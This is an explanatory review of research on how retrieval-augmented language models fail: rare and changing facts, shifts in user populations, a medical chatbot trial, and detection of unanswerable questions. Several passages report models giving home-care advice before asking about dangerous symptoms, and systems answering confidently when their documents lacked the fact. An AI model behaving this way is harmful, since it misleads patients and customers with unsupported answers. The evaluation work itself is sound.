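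Retrieval helps most on subjects the model remembers poorly. In the PopQA experiments, a 2.7-billion-parameter model using the Contriever retriever beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes hurt large models because misleading passages led them away from answers they had memorized correctly. In *Think Before You Link*, search improved an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's result by 3.8% on the full dataset and by 18.8% on entities with sparse data, but failed retrieval still accounted for 72% of the remaining errors. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that retrievers also have blind spots for rare entities.

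The gap between popular and obscure subjects also remains when a system has retrieval from the start. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested questions about images with a system that draws on Wikipedia. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly for entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. A rival system had a similar gap, but this does not prove, as the paper claims, that the document collection causes it, since both systems may also be bad at recognising obscure faces and buildings. The paper's hand count of 1,200 failures is better evidence. In 26% of them, the entity was missing from the collection. In 12.1%, the system failed to retrieve content that was in the collection, and in 8.2% it gave a wrong answer despite correct retrieval.

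### Facts that change

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) defines a time-sensitive question as one with a verifiable answer that can change. A language model's own knowledge stops at some date, which its developers may not publish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates this date by asking a model 1,713 questions about news that nobody could have predicted reliably and looking for the point in time where its accuracy drops.

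For *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Zhang, McKeown and Muresan generated questions from news articles published in November and December 2025 and checked 200 of them by hand. Without search, nine models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly, and some of the correct answers were guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models named the CIA, apparently because it is known for covert operations abroad. With up to five searches and five page visits, the best model reached 84.5%. GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service.

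In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported lower scores on 144 questions with fast-changing answers, taken from three existing collections. Many of these questions require several steps of reasoning, and one collection consists of questions that its creators revised until leading models failed.

| Model | Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | News, late 2025 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
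| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | News, late 2025 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | News, late 2025 | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 144 fast-changing questions | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 144 fast-changing questions | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 144 fast-changing questions | 16.7% | 40.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, but its training data run to August 2025 and only 21 of the 144 questions refer to 2026, so the score doesn't show that it knows half of all recent facts. Older tests have the same weakness. FreshQA, one of the three collections, keeps the same questions while their answers change, often slowly. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 46.8% on its fast-changing questions, but only 20.5% on the late-2025 news questions.

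The choice of search tool affected scores as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4 fell to 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below its score without search. In the published scores, Tavily's entire net loss of 11 questions came from one collection of 31, so this is weak evidence that search generally lowers accuracy. A developer's own search tool isn't always the best choice for its model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% on the news questions in the researchers' framework and 40.0% with Anthropic's search service.

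To find out where searches went wrong, Hu and colleagues checked whether the results contained the evidence needed for the answer. They then ran the model again with only the correct documents, and once more with the other search results added. If the model succeeded in the first rerun but failed in the second, they counted the failure as distraction. Among the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved a mistake in using evidence. A faulty query or missing evidence contributed to 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Some failures involved both kinds of problem, so better use of evidence alone would not have fixed every failure in which evidence was misused.

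In a further experiment without live search, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the correct documents, 64.6% when it also received outdated pages, and 55.6% when it received both outdated pages and newer pages on a slightly different matter. For the Album of the Year record, such a newer page might accurately report that Taylor Swift has won most often among artists, which answers a narrower question. Some of the remaining errors came from the answer key, because the researchers kept reference answers that they later found to be wrong. In the live-search tests, 76% of the annotation errors they found were answers that had changed since someone wrote the key, and an operator's own test set can go out of date in the same way.

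### Answers that no public source contains

These results partly support the view that larger models and live search will remove the problem. Search raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 10.0% to 84.5% on events it could not have seen in training, and a system that reaches 90% on last month's news has little trouble with recency itself. Larger models also remember more about moderately popular subjects, so fewer questions depend on retrieval.

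But the tests favour search. Zhang and colleagues started from major events listed on Wikipedia and collected an average of 5.3 articles about each, so a search engine had several chances to find the answer. By contrast, the shop's price for replacing a bicycle battery may appear in only one internal document. In that case, no model of any size learned it in training, and a public search engine can't return it. A live search may even make the answer worse by finding a page that matches the question's wording but gives another shop's price. If the document is also missing from the knowledge base, the assistant can only decline or guess.

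None of these experiments used a private knowledge base. The closest figure comes from *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, where the collection lacked the entity in 26% of failures. That collection was Wikipedia, which covers far more subjects than any shop's files. The share in a private system could be much higher if users often ask about subjects its documents don't cover, or close to zero if they rarely do. Measuring it requires examining the system's own failed questions.

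Changed facts also cause problems in a private collection. After the shop shortens its return period, the old policy often stays in the knowledge base with the new one, and the retriever may select both. The experiments with outdated pages suggest that a current model will usually pick the newer rule if it is given the dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A company's policy may show its date only on the first page, and splitting the document into chunks then separates the date from the rule.

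## Moving a system from one group of users to another

When a new group starts using a system, the wording and the subjects of the questions usually change together. Suppose the shop opens its support assistant to business customers. They ask about invoices and bulk discounts, which private customers rarely mention, and some paste in a whole email where a private customer would type one line. They may also leave out details the assistant needs, such as which contract they have. Controlled rewording experiments can't measure this combined effect, because they try to keep the information in the question the same.

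### Models tuned on one group's messages

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a method called LENS to compare groups of real users. The data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening message, or prompt, of each conversation classified as English, together with the model's response. They then removed exact duplicates, which left about 479,000 pairs.

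They divided these pairs by time, user group and place. The time split has 12 equal periods. The user groups are based on when each user first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day, with each IP address treated as one user. Eight groups had enough data. The nine places include California, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

They built 27 tuning sets from these divisions and used each one to tune three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B), producing 81 tuned models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been separately trained to follow instructions, so each tuned model learned how to respond to users largely from one group's prompts. Pairing the tuning sets with later periods or other groups gave 192 settings, such as tuning on Tokyo's prompts and testing on California's.

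In each setting, the transferred model and an "oracle" answered the same 100 prompts from a group the transferred model wasn't tuned on. The oracle was the same base model tuned on other prompts from that group. GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the transferred model lost.

Seegmiller and Preum used several measures of how far the prompts themselves had shifted, and MAUVE separated shifted from unshifted collections best. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two collections have the same mix of texts. The calculation starts with 1,000 prompts from the tuning set and 1,000 from the target group. The language model turns each prompt into an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters. Let P be the list of shares that the tuning prompts have in each cluster, and Q the same list for the target prompts.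 MAUVE compares both with a mixture of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

KL(P‖R) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Rᵢ)

The second line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all clusters i. It is 0 if P and R are identical and grows when P has a large share in clusters that are rare in R. If the shop's three question types were the clusters and λ were 0.5, the mixture would be 55% orders, 25% returns and 20% repairs. KL(P‖R) would be 0.099 and KL(Q‖R) 0.068. MAUVE is the area under the curve produced by repeating this for every λ and rescaling the divergences so that 0 becomes 1 and very large values approach 0.

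The figures below are averages over the three base models. The last three columns add up to slightly less than 100%, as in the published results.

| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

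A larger model didn't help. Between user groups, Qwen2.5 lost 88% of comparisons with 7 billion parameters and 89% with 14 billion.

### What the loss rates measure

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average loss rate over all settings, not a 73% fall in quality. A loss rate measures how often one response is worse than another, but not by how much. If both models' answers were always correct but the oracle's layout always suited its users slightly better, the transferred model could lose every comparison without giving a wrong answer. LENS has no separate measure of correctness, and many of the prompts have no correct answer because people asked for tweets, film scripts and CVs as well as facts.

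The results for user groups and places are also strangely one-sided. Excluding ties, the oracle won 98% of comparisons between user groups and 99% between places. Better data in some groups can't explain this, because every group was paired with every other in both directions, and good data would also have helped a group's model when it was tested on other groups.

Repetition within a group may explain part of it. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the contrast between source and target, and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. One template, which asked for a very short reply to a message, appeared several times. Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove these variants. If an oracle was tuned on many versions of a template and the OpenAI model's responses to them, testing it on another version is close to testing it on its tuning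 data. Places may have the same problem. Two of the prompts picked as typical of Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and one person could have written both. A test that put all of each person's prompts in either the tuning set or the test set would separate a group's shared habits from those of a few individuals.

The paper also reports no control in which two models learn from different samples of the same group. Such models should beat each other about equally often, and a clear imbalance would point to a fault in the procedure, such as a judge biased towards whichever response comes first. The random samples in the table served only as a baseline for the measures of shift. A faulty judge is unlikely to explain the whole result, since transferred models won 37% of the comparisons across time under the same judge. But without the control, it is unclear how much of the 87%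 is due to the change of users.

The time results look milder partly because the oracle there was a weaker baseline. For prompts from period 5, one transferred model was tuned on periods 0 to 2 and its oracle on periods 0 to 5. Half of the oracle's prompts therefore came from the same periods as the transferred model's, and only about a sixth came from period 5. An oracle for a user group or a place was tuned entirely on the target group. The loss rates of 44% for time and 87% for users therefore don't show that a change of users does twice as much harm as the passage of time, although MAUVE does rank the user groups as more alike than the time periods. Within the time split, where all the oracles followed the same design, the loss rate tended to rise as the tuning data got older.

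Comparing user groups with places is a fairer test of whether MAUVE predicts harm, because their oracles were built in similar ways. MAUVE was 0.61 for user groups and 0.05 for places, yet the loss rates were almost equal. Both rates were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. Among places, MAUVE had some predictive value. California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model tuned on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's prompts, compared with an average of 88%.

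In principle, though, MAUVE can't rank shifts by the harm they do, because its value stays the same when P and Q are swapped. In the shop's table, moving from the tuning mix to the deployment mix lowered accuracy by 16.5 points. The reverse move would raise it by the same amount and have the same MAUVE.

Some of the difference between places comes from language. One of the Paris prompts in the supposedly English data is in French: "explique de manière claire pour ma documentation ma pipeline". One example doesn't show how often the language filter failed, but a model that answers French requests in English would lose for a reason that has little to do with regional habits.

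These results give an operator who tunes a small model on logged prompts a good reason to include prompts from every group that will use it. They are much weaker evidence about a general-purpose model that has already learned from many kinds of users, and they don't estimate how many more wrong answers a new group would receive.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, counted right and wrong answers in a randomized trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, which ran from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions.

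Each participant received up to two scenarios, chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Command R+ searched the internet before answering, which is a form of RAG. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

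On their own, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the participants using a model identified one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

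The gap for actions is modest because the models weren't good at choosing them even on their own. Llama 3 alone was right in 48.8% of cases, which was not significantly better than the people who used it. The gap for conditions is much larger, but part of it may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

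### Where the correct condition got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the chats for the conditions the models had mentioned, which divides the loss into two steps.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

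About 26 percentage points disappeared between the full scenario and the chat, and at least 34 more between the chat and the participant's answer.

Missing information explains much of the loss in the chats. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the opening message contained only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The participants could see the whole scenario, but it included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so they had to decide which details mattered.

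Leaving out a fact that the answer depends on is a different problem from wording a question differently. If someone mentions a headache but not a stiff neck, the system may reasonably suggest rest, even though that advice could be dangerous for them. The business customers who don't mention their contract create the same problem. Improving the retriever or the language model won't recover a fact that nobody has supplied, so the system has to ask for it.

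The models also gave very different answers to similar messages. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, describes two participants who had the scenario with bleeding around the brain. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who called it "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. In other chats, a model gave a correct response and then added wrong ones when the participant added details, or focused on a minor term such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

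When a model mentioned the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Some participants had asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could suggest. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident.

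The kinds of tests developers run before release didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Tests with simulated patients were little better. The researchers replaced each participant with GPT-4o, giving it the scenario and telling it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario had no relation to the real participants' scores. Their choices of action were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did.

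### Objections and newer systems

The trial has two limits, both raised in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Stanford's Ethan Goh pointed out that people may describe an invented case differently from their own illness. This could bias the result either way, because real patients can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but they don't have their symptoms listed for them. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had retired the model tested and that its current models answer health questions much better, citing internal data.

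The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, so better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem. Whether newer models ask for missing information matters more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using four cases in which the first message sounds harmless and later messages reveal a danger. In one, a patient who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin.

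In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first response included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, the number fell to 0 of 12. The models still didn't always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models first asked about chronic illness or medication without the instruction, and only one did with it. Early advice isn't always unsafe, and the models corrected almost every dangerous plan once the patient stated it. The researchers ran each combination only once, with scripted patients, so the experiment shows that current models can still behave this way but not how often they do with real users.

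Users may also include other people's opinions in their questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases built from 30 scenarios. As Hua and colleagues summarize it, the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. Its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how the test questions are posed. That objection applies less to the Oxford trial, where participants chose their own words.

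The best evidence that asking patients questions helps them comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chat agents. One agent used Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than an instruction to stay on medical topics, and let the user lead the conversation. The other four pressed for more information, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose. Their accuracy was on average 27.57% higher than the user-led agent's. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

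Accuracy here means that one of up to five diagnoses the agent suggested matched the one a clinician had given the participant. This measure is closer to the Oxford trial's count of conditions mentioned in a chat than to its count of participants' answers. The interviews address the information missing from the chats, but Breda and colleagues didn't measure whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may already have had it when they described their symptoms to the agent, which would have made the agent's task easier.

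*SymptomAI* also directly compares two populations. Breda and colleagues collected symptom descriptions and diagnoses from 1,509 people in a general US survey panel, whose illnesses differed considerably from those of the Fitbit users. An automatic rater put accuracy at 77.7% for the Fitbit users and 72.6% for the panel. Breda and colleagues describe this as similar performance, and the 5.1-point drop is small compared with the loss in the Oxford results, but the error rate was nearly a quarter higher for the panel (27.4% versus 22.3%). Because the mix of illnesses also differed, the two averages don't show whether panel members received worse answers about the same illnesses or had illnesses that are harder to diagnose.

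Moving a system to another country could add differences in language and available health services. The Oxford researchers plan to repeat their trial in other countries and languages. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a similar randomized trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compares a language model with ordinary internet search. Its registry entry lists it as completed.

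## Recognising a question the system cannot answer

If a business customer asks the shop's assistant about a bulk discount that no document mentions, declining the question or passing it to staff does less harm than inventing a discount. In selective answering, the system scores each question, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines.

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate (the share of questions the system answers) and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose the assistant receives 100 questions. It would correctly answer 47 of the 50 with scores above 0.8, 21 of the 30 with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and 6 of the 20 with lower scores. If it answers all 100, it gets 74% right. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers 80 and gets 85% right. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers 50 and gets 94% right.

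The best threshold depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, give a system 1 point for a right answer, subtract w points for a wrong one, and give 0 for declining. If the system is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − w(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −w and declining to answer scores 0, the expected score from answering is positive when the probability p of being right is greater than w/(w + 1). With w = 4, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The rule needs an accurate estimate of p, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong.

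### One threshold for familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using a BERT model trained on SQuAD. Half of their 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, including news and trivia. BERT matched the expected answer exactly for 81% of the SQuAD questions and for 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the collection. A system that declined every question from outside SQuAD would therefore have withheld many correct answers.

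The simplest score is the probability that BERT assigned to its chosen answer. This was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but still too high. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. A single threshold therefore accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions while rejecting correct answers to familiar ones.

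To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second, much simpler model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another collection, which represented the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. The unfamiliar test questions always came from a third collection. The figures below are averages over 20 pairings of the second and third collections.

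| Score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right above wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator kept about 70% of its gain at 80% accuracy when it was trained only on SQuAD. The second collection helped most when it resembled the unfamiliar test questions, and no collection helped much with HotpotQA, which requires multi-step reasoning. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over BERT's own probability, because the threshold had to suit only one group of questions.

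The grading causes part of the gap between the calibrator and a perfect ranking. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors for one pairing and found that 62 were acceptable answers that didn't match the answer key exactly.

Low confidence is also a poor sign that the answer is missing. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look like the originals but have no answer in the passage. When the calibrator treated every low-confidence question as unanswerable, it scored 54.0% even with the best threshold, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that always gave the more common verdict. A model trained only on answerable questions can be confident about a plausible phrase in the passage whether or not that phrase answers the question.

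### Comparing a question with the knowledge base

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a test that uses the retriever's similarity scores instead of the language model's confidence. Nobody can compute whether a knowledge base supports an answer under their strict definition, so the test checks whether a new question fits the documents as well as questions with known answers do.

The operator first collects n questions that the knowledge base can answer and records how similar each one is to its nearest chunk. When a new question arrives, the system finds its nearest chunk in the same way. Let m be the number of known questions whose nearest chunk is at least as similar. Then

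p = 1 − (1 + m) / (1 + n)

This p-value estimates how often an answerable question would fit the documents worse than the new one. If the shop has 199 known questions and 193 of them are at least as similar to their nearest chunk as the new question is to its nearest chunk, p is 1 − 194/200 = 0.03. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the system flags the new question as unanswerable.

The cut-off should also limit false alarms to about 5% of answerable questions, if they resemble the known ones. A shift in phrasing breaks that condition. In the earlier example, the nearest chunk scored 0.62 for "How do I return an item?" and 0.57 for "shoes dont fit what now", although the shop's documents answer both. If many customers write like this, the test will flag more than 5% of answerable questions.

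Li and colleagues tested seven scores built from these similarities, including the closest match alone and "energy", which combines the 32 closest. They used Contriever as the retriever and two medical knowledge bases, one containing 18 textbooks and the other PubMed research abstracts. For each knowledge base, the known answerable questions came from a collection based on its documents, and questions from other collections counted as unanswerable. "Caught" in the table is the share of unanswerable questions that the test flagged with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. The textbook results use energy and the PubMed results use the closest match, the best overall score for each.

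| Questions treated as unanswerable | Textbooks, AUROC | Textbooks, caught | PubMed, AUROC | PubMed, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MMLU) | 0.860 | 54% | 0.744 | 48% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.949 | 70% | 0.829 | 48% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.974 | 87% | 0.657 | 17% |
| General web searches | 0.999 | 99% | 0.994 | 98% |
| Common sense | 1.000 | 100% | 0.999 | 100% |

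The test caught nearly all questions from far outside the subject. Unanswerable questions close to the subject were much harder to catch, and these are probably the kind a specialised system mostly receives. For example, many customers may ask a shop whether they can lease a bicycle that its documents only offer for sale.

The near results are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues labelled questions by collection without checking each one against the documents. A medical textbook may well answer a medical exam question from another collection, and PubMed abstracts may answer many of the BioASQ questions. Some of the apparent misses could therefore be correct. Some of the successes may also come from differences in style, because the test flags questions that differ from the known ones, and answerable questions can differ from them too.

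Many operators have no collection of known answerable questions before release. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions from individual chunks as stand-ins. For PubMed, the generated questions gave almost the same results as real ones. For the textbooks, they fitted the documents less closely than the real exam questions did, which made the threshold too lenient. Using energy, the test then caught 44% of PubMedQA research questions, down from 73%. The published error rates imply that false alarms also fell, from about 5% to 2%, so the operator would not have had the trade-off they chose.

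A retriever can find good passages and still do poorly on this test. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on medical searches, led to the most accurate answers on the textbook questions but had the lowest AUROC for detecting unanswerable ones. Asking a language model to rate the relevance of the retrieved text did worse still. On PubMedQA questions with the textbooks as the knowledge base, GPT-3.5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.16 and GPT-4's 0.21, well below chance. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current LLM judges.

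After flagging a question, a system can decline, ask a person, search more widely or let the language model answer from memory. Answering from memory can work better than using unhelpful passages, as in the PopQA experiments. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 answered 48.6% of the PubMedQA questions correctly from memory but only 22.9% when it also received passages from the textbooks.

### Why balanced tests flatter detectors

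Li and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In live traffic, unanswerable questions may be rare, and false alarms then come from a much larger group than correct ones. If a share u of all questions is unanswerable, the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable is

u × detection rate / [u × detection rate + (1 − u) × false alarm rate]

A detector that catches 70% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 5% of answerable ones would give these results for 10,000 questions:

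| Unanswerable share of traffic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 2% | 140 | 490 | 22% |

Raising the detection rate does little to improve the result in the last row. If the detector caught all 200 unanswerable questions, only 29% of its flags would be correct, because the 490 false alarms would remain. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 70% of the unanswerable questions, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.4%.

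Whether 22% is acceptable depends on what the assistant does after a flag. Running 490 unnecessary searches may do little harm, but refusing 490 customers denies them answers that the system might have given correctly. The same arithmetic applies to Kamath and colleagues' half-and-half mixture, so an operator can't take a threshold from their experiment and expect 80% accuracy on other traffic.

### Relevant passages can still be insufficient

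A passage can be relevant to a question and still lack the fact needed to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and a second gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second, both passages are still about the right film, but no reader can get the answer from them.

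The earlier study *Sufficient Context* (2024) based this distinction on whether a diligent reader could answer from the supplied text alone. Chen and colleagues report its finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. They don't name the model, but GPT-3.5 also did worse when it received irrelevant textbook passages.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether language models can themselves detect when the documents lack the answer. They told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" in that case, and gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. Phi-4 was the best at declining, but it still answered 40.0% of the questions with insufficient passages and declined 18.3% of those with sufficient ones. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% and declined 11.7%. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, answered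 nearly every question. The experiment did not include any of the largest commercial models.

Testing a sufficiency detector is difficult because a detector can pass an easy test just by counting words. On SQuAD 2.0, the share of a question's words that appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage. The medical experiments also contrasted far and near questions, but in SQuAD 2.0 people wrote the near questions specifically to have no answer in the passage.

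The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which a detector ranks the sufficient case above the insufficient one. Chance is 0.5, as with AUROC. Chen and colleagues built most of their pairs by replacing a needed passage, removing one, or changing the question while keeping the passages. They also checked for other clues that could distinguish the two cases. On IIRC, one of their six collections, ranking by the number of passages alone scored 0.891.

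Their own detector, RINSE, adds up three measures with equal weight. The first checks whether the passages match every part of the question. The second uses a small reading model to look for a phrase that it scores higher than "no answer". The third takes the internal state of Qwen2.5-1.5B after it has read the question and up to five passages, and measures how far that state points towards the states seen when the evidence was sufficient. None of these measures requires generating an answer.

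| Detector | Average, six collections | SQuAD 2.0 | NeoQA (invented news) | Pairs from real retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked whether the text suffices | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.676 | 0.800 |
| Self-RAG, a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, asked as GPT-6 Luna was | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.514 | not reported |

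The comparison with GPT-6 Luna understates what that model can do. It answered only yes or no, so it gave both members of a pair the same answer in 26% to 57% of cases, and each tie counted as half a success. RINSE produces a graded score and rarely ties. Restricting the IIRC test to pairs with equal numbers of passages also lowered RINSE's result from 0.926 to 0.773, level with GPT-6 Luna at 0.774.

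Results on NeoQA are the clearest evidence against relying on the language model's confidence. The news events in NeoQA are invented, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Four methods that judge a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on this dataset, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers seemed to have about the same confidence whether or not it was given the fact it needed.

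As a gate in front of the 12 models, RINSE reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases from 86.1% to 78.3%. Half the test cases were insufficient, and the trade-off is worse when such cases are rarer. If 2% of 10,000 live questions had insufficient passages, the same gate would prevent about 25 unsupported answers and block about 760 supported ones. An operator would need a much lower threshold, or would have to use the flag only to start another search.

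In that second use, it helps if the detector also names the missing fact. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to do this. When asked where the director of *Home Alone* was born, a system may first retrieve only his name, Chris Columbus. The detector identifies his country of birth as missing, and the system adds this to its next search. With Llama 3 8B writing the answers and BM25 retrieving, the system matched 43.3% of HotpotQA answers exactly, compared with 32.7% for the best rival in the same setting. The system also kept only selected sentences from each document, which may account for part of the gain.

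### Questions with verified missing answers

An operator can test a finished system with knowledge-gap canaries, which are questions whose answers someone has verified are absent from the knowledge base. In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues ran such a test on three commercial RAG products. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, then checked the collection and found 18 questions whose answers were missing because the chosen page didn't state the fact. They kept these as canaries and asked each product every question three times, giving 54 canary trials per product.

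| Product | Language model | Canary trials answered | Answered correctly | All questions declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 11.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI RAG | GPT-5.4 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini RAG | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.2% | 97.0% |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the largest difference between them. Gemini RAG answered nearly every canary, and was right more than half the time because its language model had learned many public facts in training. The model would not have learned a shop's private prices, so Do Rosario and colleagues expect Gemini RAG to make up answers about them, though they didn't test this.

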